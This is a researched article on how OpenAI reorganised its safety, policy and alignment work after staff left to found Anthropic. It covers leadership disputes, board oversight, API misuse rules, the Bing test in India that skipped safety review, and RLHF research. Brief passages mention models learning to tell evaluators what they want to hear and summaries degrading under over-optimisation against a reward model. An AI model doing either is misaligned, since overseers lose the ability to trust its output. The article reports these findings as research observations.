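# How OpenAI rebuilt its safety and policy teams after the departures that founded Anthropic

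## Who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, and which jobs they left empty

Between December 2020 and early 2021, OpenAI lost a group of senior staff, most of whom founded or joined Anthropic, now one of its chief rivals. They included the heads of research, of safety and policy, and of interpretability. The head of the alignment team left in the same weeks, mostly for his own reasons. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, but in 2019 it added a "capped-profit" arm, which limits what investors can earn, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. It had to fill the empty posts, or do without them, just as it was acquiring its first paying customers.

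### Safety and policy work at OpenAI in 2020

In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model. It had learned to predict the next word from a very large body of text, which enabled it to write, translate and answer questions. Soon afterwards the company released its first commercial product, an API (application programming interface) that let outside programmers send text to the model and receive a continuation. The year-end *Organizational update* (OpenAI, 2020) featured both most prominently. The API mattered a good deal to the people working on safety because outsiders were now using the model for their own purposes.

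Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, while capabilities research tries to make them more able, whatever people use them for. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) gives OpenAI's goal as AGI that is aligned with human values and follows human intent. The alignment problem was easy to see in GPT-3, which predicted what text on the internet would say next, while a customer who typed in a request wanted help with it. Paul Christiano ran the Reflection team, OpenAI's main alignment group, later renamed the Alignment team. In the autumn of 2020 he argued in a job advertisement, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, that this mismatch between what the model did and what customers wanted mattered to OpenAI's profits as well as to the long-run danger from AI.

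The team had seven members. Its main tool was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers from a language model and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. Further training then rewards the language model for answers that the reward model scores highly.

About a fifth of the team's effort went into practical alignment, which meant applying such methods to the API so that the models a company currently deploys behave as intended. Three fifths went into scalable alignment, meaning methods that should still work on models whose output people can no longer judge unaided. The test case was summarising more text than a human trainer had time to read. Weaker models that handled short passages helped people oversee stronger models that handled long ones. The remaining fifth went to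 conceptual questions and to experiments with debates between humans. Christiano hoped that ideas would move from concept to prototype to product. In the advertisement, the team also acknowledged that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, still thought its work "pretty doomed" because he believed it was pushing the hard difficulties into the vaguest part of the plan.

Chris Olah led OpenAI's research on interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Training produces these parts as numbers that nobody writes by hand. Some of the research traced "circuits", small sets of connected units that together detect something recognisable. Other work found "multimodal neurons", single units that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings or written words. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round, it listed both among its team's earlier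 research, along with GPT-3 and learning from human preferences (Anthropic, 2021).

"Policy" at an AI company covers both policy research (in-house study of AI's effects, risks and governance) and public policy (dealings with governments and legislators). Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, was OpenAI's policy director. According to a profile from those years on the OECD's website, *Jack Clark*, he worked mostly on policy and safety issues and helped develop the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in AI.

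These groups overlapped with the people building bigger models. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research in 2020 and now Anthropic's chief executive, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic's future founders had been among the first to recognise "scaling laws", the pattern that simple algorithms get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when given more computation and data. The journalist Karen Hao writes in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, that scaling laws, code generation and RLHF all began at OpenAI as AI safety projects. So OpenAI lost capabilities researchers as well as safety staff, and several of those who left did both kinds of work.

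### The leavers

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016, and by 2020 he was setting its research direction with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Staff learned at a December meeting that he was leaving, and OpenAI announced it publicly on 29 December. In the announcement, OpenAI said that he and "a handful" of others were planning a new project, and it put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships.

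Those who left included Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, who had been vice president of safety and policy, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Clark and Olah announced on Twitter that they were leaving too. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, one contributor passed on a report from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Benjamin Mann had also gone. Brown and Mann were listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, and McCandlish and Henighan had worked on scaling laws. Another contributor used LinkedIn profiles to date Daniela Amodei's exit to December, Nicholas Joseph's to January and Amanda Askell's to February. Danny Hernandez, who had written OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* with Dario Amodei, also moved to Anthropic, though the date is less certain.

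That makes eleven people who went from OpenAI to Anthropic. AI Business's headline gave the same number, based on the two siblings and "at least nine" others. Other totals differ, partly because they measure different things. In a March 2026 article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Wall Street Journal reporters Keach Hagey and Berber Jin put the exodus at the siblings and nearly a dozen more. Fortune (2026) refers to seven former OpenAI leaders, counting only Anthropic's founders. Hagey and Jin report that one of those co-founders had been laid off from OpenAI years earlier, so the founders were not all part of the exodus.

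Not everyone who left in those months went to Anthropic. The forum thread also lists Jacob Jackson, who left to build his own project, same.energy. The more important exception is Christiano, who left at the end of January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to do theoretical work.

In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session that spring, Christiano wrote that he left mainly because he wanted to work on conceptual problems and OpenAI was not the best place to do that. He said he would probably have left sooner if Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, had not departed and left him managing the alignment team. But he also called it "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he left when the others did. Many of the people he used to talk with had gone, so he had less reason to stay. The departures had also shaken up safety work at OpenAI, which felt to him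 like a good moment to change his own team's management, though he said this might be a rationalisation. He still recommended OpenAI as a place to do applied alignment work.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The Foundation credits him with leading alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, but by his own account he took over the team from Irving partway through that period.

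One commenter on the forum thread took the loss of Amodei, Olah and Clark as evidence that OpenAI was making AI risk worse, and said the biggest remaining uncertainty was what Christiano's team would do. After learning that Christiano had also left, commenters discussed whether any alignment research remained at the company. Former staff still disagree about how much of that research OpenAI lost in the split.

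### Why they left

In its announcement, OpenAI warmly thanked Dario Amodei, quoted him saying that both sides share the goal of safe AGI, and said it looked forward to a collaborative relationship. The only hint of disagreement is a remark that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research".

Five months later, Waters and Kruppa (2021) wrote more bluntly in the Financial Times article *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* that the break came from differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment. They cited two people familiar with the split, according to the sentence that Matuschak (2023) reproduces in *Anthropic AI*, a page of research notes. The notes also include the Amodei siblings' own account from 2022, which doesn't mention Microsoft. Dario Amodei said they had been making a focused bet on scaling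 combined with safety inside a larger organisation, and came to want an organisation devoted entirely to that bet.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker drew on notes Amodei had kept to report a more specific grievance, about the "merge-and-assist" clause of OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles. As Tech Brew summarises it, the clause would require OpenAI to stop competing with another developer that came closer to building AGI safely, and to give that rival its resources. It was meant to prevent a reckless race at the end. During the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, Amodei gave the chief executive, Sam Altman, a ranked list of safety demands with keeping this clause at the top, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger, and so stop OpenAI from keeping its promise. In New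 Yorker passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Amodei says that 80 percent of the charter "was just betrayed". By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed even as Amodei pointed to the text, until another colleague confirmed it. Altman says he does not remember this.

It is a serious charge, but it cannot explain the timing by itself. Amodei stayed for another year and a half, and in November 2019, after the deal, he took a promotion. Hagey and Jin fill in the interval with a long struggle over power and credit, based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Their story starts early. In the fall of 2017 an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies and the US government coordinate on advanced AI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, saw in this a way to raise money: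 OpenAI could sell AGI to governments, namely the nuclear powers of the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought that close to treason and considered quitting. (Brockman has since said that he was not serious.)

In 2018, after Elon Musk's exit, Dario Amodei agreed to stay because Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing badly. Against Altman's wishes, Dario and Daniela Amodei later kept Brockman off the language-model project, which Daniela was co-leading. Dario also felt he got too little recognition, and his promotion came with a written assurance that he would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, according to Altman's email to the board, he agreed not to denigrate other people's projects.

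The truce lasted a few months. Altman then summoned the Amodei siblings to a meeting and accused them of plotting against him by urging colleagues to complain about him to the board. He said another executive had told him this. Daniela Amodei brought in the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said it. The New Yorker gives a similar account, based on Amodei's notes, that includes the word "coup". Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior". By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman had the executives write reviews of one another, which started another fight between Brockman and Daniela Amodei.

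Late in 2020, Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei's conditions were that he report directly to the board and not work with Brockman. The first would have removed the head of research from the chief executive's authority, so it is hard to see how Altman could have accepted it and still run the company in the ordinary sense.

Sutskever remembers a larger demand. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from his testimony on 1 October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, includes questions about a memo he had written for the board. In it he faulted Altman for not taking a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he thought the conditions were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright, though he also said he did not know exactly what they were. He was involved in the dispute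 himself, and his memo put the episode under the heading "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". The testimony does not date the demands, so they may belong to an earlier round of the argument than the conversation at the house.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that explained the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of company. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities that AGI brings. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. So he objected to the balance at OpenAI rather than to commerce itself, which fits both the Financial Times report and the line about product development in OpenAI's farewell. Anthropic also went on to sell models on a large scale.

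Hao combines the personal and principled explanations. In her account, Anthropic's founders disagreed with Altman about how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. Amodei took it very seriously, so what might have seemed like ordinary executive manoeuvring, such as the lack of openness about the Microsoft deal, looked to him like a danger to humanity. This seems the most plausible reading, because it explains why the same people cared so much about both a contract clause and a feud over who worked on what. It is also the most flattering to Anthropic. The detailed accounts from 2026 appeared when the two firms were competing hard and preparing to go public, and much of the detail comes from one side's notes. Amodei explained the split more briefly to Bloomberg in June 2026, saying there is no point arguing with someone when "you don't have the same vision and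 you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026).

The causes of the departures required different responses from OpenAI. New budgets and reporting lines could help keep research from losing out to products, but they could do little about distrust of Altman, who remained chief executive. Once the Amodeis had left, OpenAI no longer needed to resolve their feud with Brockman.

### The empty posts

Most of the functions below lost the person in charge. The last lost several of its leading researchers at once.

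| Function | Who left | Post or work at OpenAI | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of research | Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | December 2020 |
| Management of safety and policy | Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | December 2020 |
| Policy research and public policy | Jack Clark | Policy director | Around the end of 2020 |
| Interpretability | Chris Olah | Lead of interpretability research | Around the end of 2020 |
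| Alignment | Paul Christiano | Head of the Reflection team | End of January 2021 |
| Language models and scaling | Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan | GPT-3 and scaling laws | Around the end of 2020 |

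## New reporting lines and safety work built around the product

OpenAI reorganized its management first, announcing in December 2020 that Mira Murati would lead research, product and partnerships as a senior vice president. The company said the aim was "to put greater focus on the integration of research, product, and safety". In explaining her promotion, it cited her work helping to lead the rollout of the API. Altman called safety a company-wide priority and "a key part of Mira's new role", though it was not in her title. OpenAI did not name a successor to Daniela Amodei in the announcement.

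### One executive for research, product and safety

A vice president responsible only for safety and policy, as Daniela Amodei was, can object to a release without missing her own targets. If the head of product disagrees, the chief executive has to hear them both and decide. But it is hard for her to get involved early enough, because product staff may not show her anything until it is nearly finished. She also needs other people's engineers to fix the problems her team finds.

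Murati didn't have that difficulty because she ran both sides. She could put safety staff on a product from the start, move engineers onto a fix, and use customers' experience to guide the research. She described something close to this in the announcement, saying OpenAI would use its models carefully in products and so "gain experience with safe deployment". She also promised that it would keep publishing research on AI's effects, whatever its immediate product goals.

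The drawback is that one person is responsible for both the launch date and the testing that might delay it. When the two conflict, that person can decide between them without Altman or the board learning that there was a choice. Fortune (2024) reported that Murati often had to mediate arguments between safety-minded researchers and more eager commercial staff. The magazine's sources said staff got nine days for safety testing of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It is hard to say whether a separate vice president would have won them more time, since OpenAI had one in 2020 and its executives still fought.

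On 5 May 2022 Murati became chief technology officer, succeeding Greg Brockman, who became president. Altman (2022), in *OpenAI leadership team update*, praised her for running research, product and partnerships and for bringing them together to release DALL·E, the company's image generator, but did not mention safety. The omission proves little in a short notice about four executives, though he had emphasized safety when he announced her previous job. Murati stayed until September 2024, so the arrangement lasted nearly four years under her. OpenAI returned to the idea in 2026, when it merged its safety and research groups.

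### Changes on the board

The split also affected the nonprofit's board of directors, which could overrule Altman. One director, Holden Karnofsky, ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and was Daniela Amodei's husband. He had already disagreed with management over the capped-profit arm. In New Yorker passages that Zvi quotes, he objected that the new structure badly undervalued the nonprofit, and notes from the time record him voting against it. The minutes record an abstention, however, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

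Karnofsky left the board in 2021, while his wife was building a competitor. Two people with policy backgrounds joined that year. On 3 May OpenAI (2021) announced the appointment of Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, and said its goal required expertise in public policy as well as technology. Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, followed on 8 September. She had earlier worked on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy. In its announcement OpenAI (2021) pointed to a paper she had co-written, which called for new ways of testing AI models and for sharing information about AI accidents. The board therefore still had a member who worked on AI risk after Karnofsky left.

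But directors can only oversee what they hear about. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes several times, according to Fortune (2024). At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, she testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Tasha McCauley, a director since November 2018, told the same jury that the nonprofit structure relied on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed, and that directors came to doubt what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra.

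Toner and McCauley both voted to fire Altman in November 2023, so they have a reason to defend that decision. Toner lost her seat after Altman returned, having held it for a little over two years. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety and policy at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that the directors who joined afterwards lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

### Rules for the API's customers

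Much of the new safety work concerned the API. OpenAI began giving developers access in June 2020, but kept a waiting list until late 2021. It reviewed what customers proposed to build and limited how much text an application could generate and how quickly. Separate guidelines covered what applications could be used for and what they could produce. According to the First Amendment Coalition's summary of a November 2021 ITPro report, OpenAI did not let applications knowingly generate political, sexually explicit, violent, harmful or hateful content.

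Campbell joined in mid-2021 to help set up the safety policies and processes for the API, and later moved to policy research. Two teams came to share the work. Applied Safety dealt mainly with how the models behaved in products, and Trust and Safety with customers who misused them. Most of this work was new because OpenAI had no API customers before mid-2020, so it would be a stretch to call either team a replacement for what the company lost in the split.

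OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) describes the routine the company had developed by then. Before a release, staff assessed the risks with safety evaluations and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They gave the model to a small group of users first, and for riskier uses they ran a pilot with a few customers. They then monitored how people used it and reviewed incidents and major launches to see what they had missed. OpenAI said it ended the waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect misuse and respond to it.

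The post's eight authors included Jan Leike, who by then led the alignment team, and Miles Brundage of policy research, alongside people who worked on product safety. This mix gives some idea of how far the integration had gone. The authors thank Murati and Toner for their comments, and also thank Jack Clark, who had left for Anthropic more than a year earlier, so the split had not ended all professional contact.

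### What misuse taught OpenAI

OpenAI had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018, with particular attention to influence operations, which are organised campaigns to mislead the public. Its first rules and detection tools therefore targeted misleading political text from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model that writes code. By March 2022 it had caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them for other purposes, such as producing spam for dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies.

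One rule, a limit on the length of the model's output, shows how the routine worked:

1. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading texts by hand. OpenAI concluded that long texts were a likely route to harm, and it set a maximum length.
2. It then ran a pilot with a small number of customers to find out under what conditions it could safely allow longer writing.
3. The pilot indicated that the limits had little effect on how often customers broke its policies.
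4. Staff came to believe that short posts might be the greater risk, because they can amplify misleading content or get more people to engage with it.

This is a fair example of deployment correcting a theory that had seemed sensible, though the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. OpenAI published no figures from the pilot, and staff could count only the violations they detected. A small group of customers working closely with the company was also unlikely to include anyone running a covert propaganda campaign. The pilot could show that length limits did little about ordinary rule-breaking, but much less about the operations the limits were meant to stop.

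Staff also found that academic tests of language models were poorly suited to their problems. Some measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, while others put every kind of harm under "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers mostly wanted the model to write. To police customers' use, OpenAI built its own classifiers, programs that flag erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It also used them to filter the text on which it trained later models. OpenAI admitted that it had filtered GPT-3's training text less aggressively than it might have, because staff had thought of the model as an internal research project. It also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

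The post's most hopeful claim is that safety is often good for business. Customers strongly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow users' intentions, and rate limits meant to deter spammers also helped honest customers control their bills. OpenAI did not expect this to hold every time. It wrote that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, which would mean giving up immediate profit. It said it was committed to safety and policy research "even when they trade off with commercial utility". Later that year, Microsoft, its largest partner, put OpenAI's safety process under strain.

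### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint review panel of OpenAI and Microsoft, separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft described it in a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies set up its processes in 2021, before any law required them. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before anyone built it into another product. Staff documented the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them, including the results of adversarial tests and outside evaluations where appropriate. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

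In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot, on users in India. The chatbot was already behaving strangely months before the public launch in February 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that it disturbed an Indian user named Gupta, much as its "Sydney" persona later disturbed the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. Microsoft did not at first disclose the test or what it had learned from it, as Semafor complained at the time.

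The missing review became public in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, told the New York Times that some colleagues believed the Indian version ran on a then-unreleased GPT-4. In the article, which the NZ Herald republished, he said he had been told that Microsoft never got the safety board's approval for the test. The board found out through reports that Bing was acting oddly, he said, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Kokotajlo had this at second hand, and Microsoft flatly disputed it. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model at all, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023. (It is not obvious how a "predecessor" fits with Microsoft's earlier statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021.)

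Microsoft then reversed itself. In August 2024, US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Altman about the company's admission that an early GPT-4 had run in India before the safety approval (Warren and Trahan, 2024). They asked for a list of every other time a product had bypassed the safety process, and asked what capability threshold triggers a review.

More details came out in 2026. In the New Yorker passages that Zvi quotes, an OpenAI employee stopped McCauley as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said that it was "completely ignored". Campbell described the incident in court in May, as reported in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think this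 model had been very dangerous, but she was concerned that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with processes it could be sure people were following.

Microsoft's reversal leaves little doubt that the review was skipped. The accounts of what happened next come from former employees, but they are consistent and more troubling than the original lapse. If they are right, the review panel had no practical way to hold back the partner that had ignored it, and the directors heard about the matter only by chance. OpenAI did warn Microsoft that it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Microsoft went ahead. Because Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing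 power, a veto must have been difficult.

A later dispute about the Deployment Safety Board arose inside OpenAI. In a video deposition for the same trial, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the board's review. She checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and concluded that this was not true. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer similarly contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Murati said her complaint was about management. She wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. The Amodeis had left with the same complaint about him. The 2020 reorganisation had made safety part of Murati's job, and she could do that part well only if Altman was honest with her.

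Campbell also testified that during her years at OpenAI the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and her testimony suited their case. Under cross-examination she acknowledged that commercial AI products need a lot of computing power, like that supplied by Microsoft, but she said the mission did not necessarily need it. OpenAI's lawyers also got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's AI company, xAI. Her testimony carries some weight because OpenAI had hired her to make a product safer and she had no objection in principle to selling one.

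### Whether deployment teaches safety

OpenAI argued in 2022 that deploying its models had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. The medical spam supports this, since the company's researchers had been focused on other kinds of misuse. Microsoft executives made the point more strongly. After Roose's encounter with Sydney, the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told Axios that "you have to get it out and test it with people".

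Critics say this makes the public the test subjects. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises Mehdi's remark and favours keeping new products in the lab until their makers have fully tested them and made them safe. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, told the New York Times that he had not signed up to put things into the world and "see what happens and fix them afterward".

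Full testing is a hard standard to meet, because nobody can predict everything that millions of users will try. But OpenAI's stated method was to start small, learn, and only then expand, and the Indian test makes it hard to argue that this method worked. The limited release revealed the chatbot's behaviour months before Roose encountered it, and Microsoft still launched widely. Learning from deployment requires that someone who reads the reports can delay the next release, and nobody at OpenAI managed to do so in this case.

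The critics' argument also gets stronger as models become more capable. A company can ban a spammer after the fact, but if a model can help someone do serious and irreversible damage, even a small first release may be too large. OpenAI partly acknowledged this in a footnote to its 2022 post, where it said that some models would benefit more than others from study before deployment.

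## The alignment team under Jan Leike

Jan Leike joined OpenAI from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as head of alignment in January 2021, the same month that Paul Christiano left. Leike took over the Reflection team (later the Alignment team), and someone soon shared the news in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*.

Leike was the team's third head in about three years. According to Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Geoffrey Irving started the team in 2018 to train language models on human feedback, finished a first project in 2019, and later left for DeepMind. Christiano then took over and refined the method until it looked ready for use in products. OpenAI hired Leike from DeepMind to succeed him. Few people did this kind of work, and most of them already knew each other, which probably helped OpenAI fill the post quickly.

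### What Leike brought from DeepMind

Leike began as a theorist and wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. By December 2019 he was leading DeepMind's agent alignment team and had moved from theory to experiments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) describes his four years there as work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and "recursive reward modelling".

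Leike had also worked with OpenAI's people before. His website lists a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences that he wrote with Christiano, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and two DeepMind colleagues. So OpenAI replaced Christiano with a co-author of the paper that started the company's work on RLHF.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on tasks that, unlike board games, have no explicit score, such as answering email well or running a business. A reward model would learn the score from a user's feedback, as in RLHF. The user has to judge results but need not know how to produce them, so the system can in principle become better at the task than the user.

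This assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. But Leike and colleagues noted that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it. They suggested asking for an explanation too, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. That only helps if evaluators can recognize a bad explanation. In its August 2022 alignment plan, OpenAI conceded that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

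Recursive reward modelling extends the idea to tasks that people can't judge unaided, such as finding every flaw in a large body of code. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge. The assistant then helps them evaluate a harder task, so they can train a more capable system, which can assist with the next round. Leike and colleagues described this as a set of research questions and said it should not be taken as a plan that would achieve alignment. They also set aside the question of whose preferences a system should follow.

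The Reflection team was already doing something similar in its work on summarising long texts. By August 2022, the techniques OpenAI planned to use included recursive reward modelling, which had been part of Leike's agenda at DeepMind.

Leike explained why he joined in a post that VentureBeat quotes, praising OpenAI's reward modelling, "most notably aligning #gpt3 using human preferences", and saying he looked forward to building on it. A few months earlier, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) had described training versions of GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from a small model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate the human summaries. But when the researchers optimised too hard against the reward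 model, the summaries got worse, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

The choice of team leader mattered because researchers at OpenAI had considerable freedom. Jacob Hilton wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that the company's leaders controlled staffing and resources but largely left particular research directions to the researchers. Leike had spent several years on experiments, while Christiano had gone back to theory. OpenAI therefore kept the work it could test on its own models, and some of the conceptual work probably left with Christiano.

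Christiano seems to have thought OpenAI was still in decent shape. In the spring of 2021 he wrote that the applied effort he had helped to build still existed under Leike, and that OpenAI now had some similar efforts elsewhere in the company. He argued that such teams were valuable because even if alignment turned out not to be extremely hard, people might still fail at it by doing a poor job at the critical moment. A team with years of practice on real models would be less likely to make that mistake. If alignment did require big new ideas, OpenAI would still need people who could test them and put them to use.

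### How many of the old team stayed

Hilton's post on the forum LessWrong, published on 25 August 2022, started an argument about how much of the alignment team had stayed after the split. One of the misconceptions he listed was that most people working on alignment at OpenAI had left for Anthropic. He wrote that the main alignment group at the end of 2020, apart from interpretability, was the Reflection team. Four of its seven members still worked at OpenAI, he said, and none worked at Anthropic. Hilton was an OpenAI employee, and Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft, but he said that he had chosen to write the post and that the views were his own.

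He didn't name the seven, but he pointed readers to the summarisation paper. Seven of its nine authors have an asterisk, and the footnote describes a joint project of the Reflection team, led by Christiano. The seven are Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Daniel Ziegler, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss and Christiano. The other two authors are Dario Amodei and Alec Radford.

In *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, from the same autumn, Christiano also put the team at seven, so these are probably the people Hilton meant. But the paper's author list may not match the team's membership. The paper thanks Beth Barnes for helping to hire the workers who compared summaries, but does not list her as an author. Christiano was also looking for one or two more people, who could have arrived before the end of the year.

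It takes more guesswork to say which four stayed. Christiano had gone, and so had Stiennon, who from 2021 worked on game theory with outside funding, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Nisan Stiennon*. The evidence for the other five is indirect:

- Wu wrote a later paper with Leike and Ilya Sutskever on supervising strong models with weak ones.
- Voss appears in OpenAI's list of contributors to o1, a model from 2024.
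- Lowe led the group that put RLHF into products, and Hilton thanked him for comments on the post.
- Ouyang is the first author of the 2022 paper on InstructGPT.
- Ziegler is then the third leaver, by elimination.

Authorship is weak evidence here, because the InstructGPT paper also lists Christiano and Amanda Askell, who had left more than a year before it came out. The names of the four are therefore a reasonable inference, but less certain than Hilton's total.

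Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Hilton's statement was literally true but misleading. As he understood it, many people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety but worked in roles outside safety, including engineering. They disagreed with the leadership, mostly over safety. When Dario Amodei left, he took a good deal of engineering and research talent with him, and others went elsewhere because they had less hope of doing safety research at OpenAI without him. Habryka said he might be totally wrong, and some of his information was secondhand.

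Howie Lempel, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put names to the argument. He agreed with Hilton's figures but thought things might look different to someone who weighed people by seniority, or who counted those who had kept OpenAI's attention on safety from other teams. His list of people who went to Anthropic included:

- the two vice presidents, Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had overseen safety work or helped to direct it
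- Chris Olah, the head of interpretability
- Tom Henighan, who had done technical safety work but apparently outside the alignment team
- Jack Clark, Danny Hernandez and Askell, from policy.

That makes seven, as many as the whole Reflection team. Lempel also noted looser connections. Sam McCandlish seemed to have held a fellowship on the safety team before he built the scaling laws team, and Benjamin Mann had belonged to working groups on security and safety. Lempel used public information, some of it from LinkedIn, and warned readers not to rely on it too heavily.

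The answer changes a good deal with the group that one chooses to count:

| People counted | Size of group | At OpenAI in August 2022 | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection team | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Reflection team and the two vice presidents | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Heads of research, safety and policy, policy, interpretability, and alignment | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Everyone in alignment, other technical safety, interpretability and policy, with the two vice presidents | Unknown | Unknown | At least 7 |

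Hilton's count is the right one for judging whether OpenAI could still do alignment research. The company had kept most of the people who knew how to run RLHF on large language models, which is hard to learn from a paper. Even so, three of the seven, including the leader, had left within twenty months for places other than Anthropic.

Counting the two vice presidents changes the result from a majority who stayed to a majority who left. This is partly an effect of small numbers, but Dario Amodei has a fairly strong claim to be counted, since he had led OpenAI's safety team before his promotion and was an author of the summarisation paper. The result is starker for the leaders, all five of whom had left. That count is weak evidence about technical skill but strong evidence about who could still take an objection to Altman.

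Nobody has published the size of the widest group, which is the one Habryka cared about. Lempel listed departures but did not look in the same way for new hires or for people who stayed, so his seven names can't be turned into a retention rate. Hilton did write that several members of Olah's old team still worked at OpenAI, though most of them no longer worked on interpretability.

Hilton did not dispute the details, but he added a sentence saying that the head count was not meant as a complete picture of the split, which was more complicated than he could explain. In a December 2023 review of his post, he said his main regret was bringing up the split at all. He had wanted to show that OpenAI kept its capacity for alignment research, and he thought he should have done so without mentioning Anthropic. The four who stayed do support this version of the claim, which is better than the original.

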